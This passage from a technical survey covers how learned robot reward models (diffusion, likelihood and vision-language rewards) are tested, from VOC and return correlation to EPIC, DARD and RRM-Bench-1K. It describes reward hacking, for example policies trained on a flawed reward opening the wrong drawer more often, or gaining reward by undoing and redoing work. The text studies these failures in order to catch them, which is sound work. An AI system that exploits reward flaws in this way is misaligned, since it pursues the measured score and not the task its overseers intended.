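### Likelihood, entropy and denoising rewards

Nobody has run these experiments on a reward computed from a video or diffusion model's own predictions. The formula does not depend on how the reward is computed, so a frozen likelihood or denoising error should reweight behaviour in the same way. We do not know how these rewards would score such failures, so we cannot tell whether they would favour the wrong object.

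A VIPER model trained on videos of an arm opening the middle drawer could give wrong-object failures above-average scores, as Robometer did. An arm opening the upper drawer makes a similar approach and pull against mostly the same background, whereas a flailing arm looks wrong at almost every step. However, a model trained on a single task does not have to infer from an instruction which drawer is meant, which was Robometer's main difficulty. Standing still is also worth checking as a failure, since VIPER's robots hardly moved on one set of tasks.

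The CriticHack policies also started out able to succeed some of the time, while agents trained with VIPER or Diffusion Reward usually start from random behaviour. At first, these agents would produce almost no successes or wrong-object failures to score, so researchers would have to repeat the check as training went on.

The scale of the reward also matters. Robometer gives one number between 0 and 1 for a whole execution, but a log-likelihood adds up over every step. A difference of 1.5 per step between two behaviours becomes 375 after 250 steps, before discounting. The rule about average rewards would then apply only if b were in the hundreds. With a smaller b, the behaviours with the highest likelihood would dominate.

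How a reward fails under strong optimisation depends on which quantity it uses. Take the earlier example in which ordinary behaviour follows N(0, 1) and expert behaviour follows N(2, 1), and start from ordinary behaviour with b = 0.1:

- With the expert log-likelihood as the reward, the formula gives a mean of 1.82 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The policy ends up near the expert average but loses most of the expert's variety.
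- With the relative reward of Nuti and colleagues, it gives a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy ends up 18 standard deviations from anything the expert does.

The likelihood reward looks much safer here, but only because the most probable behaviour in this example is also typical of the expert. In images, the most probable output can be very different from a typical one. Karczewski and colleagues steered a diffusion model towards high likelihood on small photographs, and it produced blurry images. They compared these with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood. The experiment involved no agent, and a robot can't blur its own camera, so it is unclear how far the result applies to reinforcement learning.

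In CriticHack, Robometer's error was already visible in the starting policy's behaviour, and training made it more frequent. A policy can also find errors that no earlier behaviour revealed. The video generator of Su and colleagues, for example, moved outside the reward model's training data and kept its high ratings as motion disappeared. The frozen denoising reward in DIFO-NA may have failed in either of these ways, or without being exploited at all. Running the check on the starting policy would catch only errors that are already visible before training.

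The entropy reward is harder to assess because the reward for a step does not depend on the next frame. One can still add up the reward over a whole execution and compare the averages for different outcomes. Neither the theorem nor the formula applies to a reward that keeps changing, like DIFO's, and a check made before training would cover only the first version of that reward.

Re-rendering might work with likelihood rewards, at least in simulation. If the upper drawer goes back to its starting position but the arm still makes its pulling motion, the video shows something that never happens in the expert recordings, so its likelihood should fall. With the entropy reward, the result would depend on whether these unfamiliar frames made the model's next predictions more varied.

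## How learned rewards are tested

Comparing average ratings for one known failure is quick but checks only for that failure. Researchers also use broader tests, but a bad reward can pass any of them. This table orders the tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it needs | A bad reward that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour earns more than random behaviour | Two sets of recordings | One that pays for smooth movement |
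| Ratings rise with elapsed time | Successful recordings | A clock |
| Learned return correlates with true return | Recordings with true rewards | One that tracks general skill but overrates a particular failure |
| A policy trained on the reward succeeds | A robot or simulator, and a measure of success | One that is right about the best outcome and wrong about the rest |
| The distance to the true reward is small | The true reward function | One that is wrong only outside the sampled transitions |

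### Expert against random behaviour

Huang and colleagues used the first test when they compared how Diffusion Reward rated recordings of a robot operated by a human and of one acting randomly. The test catches gross errors, such as a reward with the wrong sign, which the printed formula for DIFO would produce.

But random movement differs from expert movement in almost every way. It is jerky and aimless, and it rarely touches the right object. Once a policy has learned anything, its attempts look much more like the expert's, and training depends on how the reward ranks those attempts. In CriticHack, for example, Robometer was weak at ranking successes against failures that involved the wrong object. The test should also use expert recordings that the model was not trained on.

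### Agreement with elapsed time

In a successful attempt, later frames are usually closer to completion, so value-order correlation (VOC) measures how closely a model's ratings follow the order of the frames. It needs no labels. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignored the video and returned the elapsed time as its rating. Its VOC was a perfect 1.000, higher than any reward model they tested, although it gave every finished attempt the same final rating and its ratings never fell after a setback.

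Trained models can do well on VOC for the same reason. RoboReward-4B, a vision-language model that grades attempts from 1 to 5, had a VOC of 0.807, among the highest for models built to judge robots, but it was the worst of those models at detecting lost progress. Liang and colleagues compared 18 such models in pairs, and in 52 of the 153 pairs the model with the higher VOC was worse at detecting lost progress.

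A reward that agrees poorly with time may still be useful. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to estimate progress from video frames, using the time of each frame as its label. On held-out data, its average error was 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the eleven possible labels were equally common there, as they were in training, always answering 0.5 would have given a smaller error of 0.273. Yet the model's ratings of a robot policy's attempts agreed well with a simulator's signals, with an AUROC of 0.87.

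VOC is an especially poor test of some diffusion rewards. VIPER's reward measures how expected each step is, so it could stay level throughout a good attempt. Its VOC would then be close to zero even if the reward were excellent.

### Correlation with the true return

If a simulator provides the true reward, researchers can total the learned and true rewards over each episode and correlate the totals. The result depends heavily on the choice of episodes, which may be why two groups got such different figures for DiffAIL. A high correlation is easy to get when the episodes range from hopeless to expert, because almost any sensible reward will score the expert ones higher.

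Pooling different attempts can also hide weak agreement within each one. Wu and colleagues tested a second model, which judges whether the task is complete, against the simulator's signals. On attempts by a policy trained with reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.757 across all frames but only 0.331 within individual attempts. Such a reward could help choose between attempts but give little guidance about which part of an attempt went well.

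The same model had a pooled correlation of only 0.398 on attempts the policy made before reinforcement learning. The model's parameters had not changed, so the difference came from the behaviour it was scoring. The correlation therefore depends on both the reward and the recordings, and it can change when training changes the policy.

### Training a policy on the reward

The most common test is to train a policy on the reward and measure how often the policy succeeds. This is closest to how people will use the reward, and there is some evidence that more accurate rewards produce better policies. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to grade simulated attempts, saved it at several stages, and ran reinforcement learning with each version on three tasks. The versions' accuracy on held-out recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of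 the resulting policies. But the versions ranged from an off-the-shelf model to a fully trained one, so the result does not show that accuracy can predict which of two good rewards will produce the better policy.

They also trained policies on a real robot arm, with one reward at the end of each episode. These are success rates over 20 trials, in per cent:

| Reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Opening a drawer |
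|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Human judgement | 75 | 90 |

The last row makes this a much better test because, without it, 10 per cent on the first task could mean that the learning algorithm had failed. The same algorithm reached 75 per cent with human judgements, so the problem was probably the reward.

The test by Wu and colleagues had less room to show a difference. Their starting policy already succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time in simulation, and training on the simulator's own reward raised this only to 60.7 per cent. Training on their progress reward gave 58.9 per cent, compared with 57.4 for Robometer, 53.4 for RoboReward-8B and 51.1 for TOPReward, another vision-language reward. Each figure comes from one trained policy, and its success rate varied by one to two percentage points between test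 runs, so the order of the top two learned rewards could easily be chance.

RoboReward made the policy slightly worse here, despite its good results on the real arm. One difference is that Lee and colleagues used its grade once per episode, at the end, while Wu and colleagues queried all the reward models every ten steps. A model that grades finished attempts well may give poor step-by-step feedback.

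Testing a learned reward also requires comparing the agent with the same agent trained without it, especially if the agent receives the true reward as well. In the DiTaR study, this comparison showed that VIPER and Diffusion Reward made the agents perform worse.

Even a successful policy leaves much of the reward untested. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C. If the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the trained agent still goes to A, so testing the agent doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will choose C, the worst outcome.

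### EPIC: comparing the rewards themselves

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare two reward functions without training a policy. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), gives a distance of zero to rewards that always lead to the same best policy. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

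Φ can be any bounded function of the state, such as a rating that rises as the gripper nears the bowl. The discounted sum of the added terms over an episode of T steps reduces to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), because all the other terms cancel. The first term approaches zero as the episode gets longer, and the agent cannot affect the second, which depends only on the starting state.

EPIC first removes any shaping by computing

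C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E averages over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. To see why this works, let m be the average of Φ. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. It adds γ²m − γΦ(s′), Φ(s) − γm and γm − γ²m to the other three. These additions sum to zero, so C(R′) = C(R).

EPIC then takes a sample of transitions, computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards, and turns it into a distance:

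D = sqrt((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for perfect negative correlation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that correlation ignores scale and constant offsets.

In one small grid world, two rewards led to the same best route when every move worked. When the agent could slip, the best route under one of them took a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cell with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the rewards was 0.27, although training policies in the reliable version would have made them look equivalent.

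Correlating episode returns is a less dependable way to compare rewards than EPIC. For an agent that starts at random points on a line, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The larger distance arose because the returns still contained a Φ(s_0) term, which varied with the starting point.

### What a small distance guarantees

Where Skalse and colleagues' theorem only divides pairs of rewards into hackable and unhackable, EPIC gives a graded guarantee. If π_A is the best policy for the true reward R_A and π_B the best policy for the learned reward, the true return lost by using π_B is at most

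16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is at least 1, and it is larger the worse the sampled transitions cover what the two policies do.

The bound is loose. Suppose the true reward is always 1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and K is 1. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200. The bound is 1,600 D, which is less than 200 only if D is below 0.125, and that requires a correlation above about 0.97.

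In practice EPIC was more informative than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall. They sampled transitions from random movement, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. The last column shows the true return of a new policy trained on each reward, and values nearer zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
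|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. The Mirage reward is the same as the true reward, except that a remote spot was deliberately made to give more reward than the goal. Experts almost never go there, so the distance between the two rewards is close to zero on expert transitions, but a new policy trained on the Mirage reward fails badly. Only the mixture revealed the flaw. Tests of a reward learned from expert videos can miss a flaw in the same way, and are most likely to miss it when they use the expert's own recordings.

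In the adversarial rows, the policies trained alongside the two rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. So when an adversarial method such as DIFO or DRAIL produces a good policy, that does not show that its final reward is good.

EPIC's guarantees also assume that episodes never end early. If they can, a constant added to the reward at every step acts as a survival bonus, which the EPIC distance would not reflect.

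### DARD and STARC

EPIC has a practical problem with learned rewards. Because it draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as a home robot that jumps across a room. The learned reward has had no training on anything like this, so its output there is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the independent draws with a model of what can happen next:

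C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

The model generates S′ from s and S″ from s′. Shaping still cancels, and most of the transitions are now possible. The last term still combines states that need not follow each other, but they are close together.

The resulting distance is called Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). In a task that involves avoiding bouncing balls, one learned reward produced policies as good as those trained on the true reward with helpful shaping. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690, which would suggest complete failure, while its DARD distance was 0.028. On a robot-arm task, EPIC ranked a learned reward that led to a return of 33 as closer to the true reward than one that led to a return of 82. DARD ranked the two correctly.

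DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as with small time steps and a smooth reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. This could seriously limit its use for video rewards, because adjacent frames are often almost identical. EPIC seems an even worse fit, because it would have to score jumps between unrelated frames, and a video model would assign those an extremely low probability.

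EPIC puts an upper limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimising a bad reward, but a large EPIC distance does not prove that it will lose any. According to Yu and colleagues, a 2023 framework called STARC gives both upper and lower bounds on this loss, and any other measure that does so must match STARC to within a constant factor. The lower bound can't hold in every environment at once. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so even a terrible reward causes no loss.

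All three measures need the true reward, which rarely exists outside a simulator. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a good stand-in once and comparing new rewards with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. For a real robot with only cameras, though, people usually have to label recordings instead.

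### RRM-Bench-1K

RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang and colleagues published in November 2026, contains 1,117 labelled videos of real robots. The videos cover 52 tasks and five robot bodies, with up to three cameras per attempt. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally.

Annotators marked when each part of a task succeeded, failed or came undone. A program used these marks to compute how much of the task was complete at each moment, removing credit for anything the robot later undid. The annotators also recorded whether each camera showed enough to judge the task.

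Four sets of contrasts separate success from things that usually accompany it:

- Action without effect: the robot wipes with an empty gripper or presses a switch that does not flip. An attempt that achieves the effect should get a higher final rating.
- Broken constraint: the robot grasps, carries and releases properly, but uses the wrong object or the wrong basket. An attempt that follows the instruction should score higher.
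- Achievement later lost: the robot puts a book on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over. The rating should fall.
- Decisive view hidden: one camera shows what matters and another does not. With only the second, the model should decline to judge or report more uncertainty.

The 27 evaluators included general vision-language models and models built to judge robots. The general models either compared two moments at a time or rated a whole sequence of frames.

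### Good final ratings, poor running ratings

The best evaluators were good at choosing between finished attempts at the same task. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final rating to the most complete attempt in 85 per cent of tasks, and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, did so in 75 per cent. Choosing at random would pick the most complete attempt in 44 per cent. Final ratings were also useful for filtering attempts. When Liang and colleagues kept the tenth of attempts that Robometer rated highest, all of them were full successes, compared with 47 per cent of a random selection.

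The models performed very differently on the first two contrasts. Flora-Rewarder rated 3 per cent of 34 failed attempts as highly as a typical success, Robometer rated 9 per cent that highly, and VLAC-8B, another specialised model, 72 per cent.

Tracking progress during an attempt was much harder. The researchers took the moments, one second apart, between which the true progress changed, and checked whether each rating moved in the same direction. Progress fell in only 1,702 of 17,381 cases, so a model that always answered "rising" would be right 90 per cent of the time. They therefore scored falls separately with the F1 measure, which combines precision P (the share of reported falls that were real) and recall R (the share of real falls that the model reported):

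F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best result with a single camera was 0.37, from GPT-6.1 Sol rating whole sequences. Its precision was 0.74, but its recall was 0.24, so it missed about three in four falls. Most specialised models instead reported many falls that had not happened.

Detection also depended on the cause of the fall. General models responded fairly well when a robot dropped something, but barely responded when it put an object in the wrong place. When they rated whole sequences, they detected at most 6 per cent of those placement errors. A wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. Many models were better at detecting the loss of something already achieved. Robometer detected 55 per cent of these losses, but RoboReward detected none. These last two figures are rough because they are based on only 66 such moments from seven attempts.

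Hiding the decisive view made 24 of 26 evaluators worse. None could report that its view was insufficient, partly because the general models had to answer "closer" or "further" when comparing two moments and could not abstain. The result therefore does not show that these models cannot recognise a useless view. Extra cameras helped some of them. On a subset of the videos filmed by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls rose from 0.35 with the main camera to 0.51 with all three.

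### Why selection tolerates errors that training does not

Choosing the best of several finished attempts only requires that the best one get the highest rating. An error that raises every rating equally doesn't change the choice, and neither does a missed setback in an attempt that wouldn't have been chosen anyway. The ratings also don't affect the attempts themselves.

Suppose a reward gives its highest score to a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of attempts. If the reward is used to select the best of ten attempts, about 10 per cent of selections (1 − 0.99^10) will be this failure. Selection does not change how often the failure occurs, so the rate in the next set will still be about 1 per cent. If the reward is used for training, 5,000 episodes would include about 50 such failures at the initial rate. Training would make the failure more likely each time it occurred, so it would become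 more common in later episodes.

Robometer was an almost ideal filter on RRM-Bench-1K, but in CriticHack, training on its ratings made robots open the wrong drawer more often. The tasks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that good results in selection do not guarantee good results in training.

Step-by-step rewards need even more accuracy. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two moments at a time, it recognised 35.5 per cent of falls in progress and labelled the rest as gains. If each answer became a reward of +1 or −1, a step that lost progress would earn 0.645 − 0.355 = +0.29 on average, when it should earn −1. A policy could then gain reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing its work. Nobody has trained a policy on these answers, but Wu and colleagues used a reward of the same form from their own model, and the success rate rose only from 55.6 to 56.6 per cent.

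Selecting attempts by rating can still make a policy worse if the ratings are poor enough. Wu and colleagues also rated 60 recorded attempts at each of four real tasks, then retrained the policy by imitation on the higher-rated ones. Success at opening a drawer fell from 47 to 18 per cent with ratings from an off-the-shelf vision-language model, but rose to 62 per cent with their own progress ratings, which also improved success on the other three tasks.

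### What vision-language models get wrong

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, released in January 2026, tests only the final grade. It has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and 22 vision-language models graded each example from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The main measure is the average distance from the correct grade. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 on average.

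RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. GPT-5 had 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, had 0.906. The worst model had 1.607.

The errors behind these averages vary widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.49, and its worst results included a set in which robots move objects without grasping them. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular robot. The measure also gives equal weight to grading a failure too high and grading a success too low, although the first is more dangerous for training.

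Most of the benchmark's failures are artificial. Lee and colleagues made them by cutting successful recordings short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed. People then checked every test example. Only the 1,000 examples from RoboArena, a collection of robot policy tests, contain failures that occurred naturally. Several leading models did worse on these examples. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 1.23, compared with 0.83 on the rest.

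RoboReward's training used the same kind of artificial failures. Without them, the smaller 4B model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena stayed about the same (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). Training on artificial failures therefore helped the model recognise other artificial failures, but had no measurable benefit for the natural ones in this test. It may still help on other robots, since all the RoboArena recordings come from one type of robot.

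### No diffusion reward has taken these tests

None of the 27 evaluators in the main results of RRM-Bench-1K is a diffusion-based reward, and the RoboReward benchmark covers only vision-language models. The closest equivalent to these benchmarks is the test of ViVa's values on hand-marked milestones and errors. The DiTaR study also uses shuffled and repeated frames to test whether VIPER and Diffusion Reward respond to the right things, but this test includes no failed attempts.

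The gap has practical causes. VIPER and Diffusion Reward need expert videos for each task and do not take instructions as input, so someone would have to train them on the benchmark's 52 tasks first. Their outputs also do not measure how much of a task an attempt has completed, so the test of rising and falling progress would not be a fair comparison.

A fairer test would compare whole attempts by averaging VIPER's reward over each one and checking whether successful attempts score higher than those that lacked the effect or used the wrong object. An average is better than a total because nearly every step has a negative log-likelihood, so a total would penalise longer attempts for their length.

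### An order for running the tests

Liang and colleagues recommend starting with recorded attempts, then letting the reward choose between candidates and reject known bad behaviour, then making small policy updates. Full training comes last because it puts the most pressure on the reward. Combined with the other tests, that suggests this order:

1. Check that new expert recordings score higher than random ones. Then score videos of a motionless robot, and compare the reward's results with those of a clock.
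2. Collect attempts from the policy that will be trained, label the failures by type, and compare each type with the successes, as in CriticHack's check.
3. Add the contrasts that matter for the task, including an achievement that the robot undoes and a view that hides the result.
4. If a simulator provides the true reward, compute DARD, or EPIC if impossible transitions are not a problem. Use a mixture of expert, random and policy behaviour.
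5. Use the reward to choose between finished attempts, and have people check the choices.
6. Train briefly, alongside one run without the learned reward and one with the true reward or human judgements. Measure success independently of the learned reward.
7. Label attempts by the newly trained policy and repeat the second step before training for longer. If the reward trained alongside the policy, freeze it and train a new policy from scratch before reusing it.
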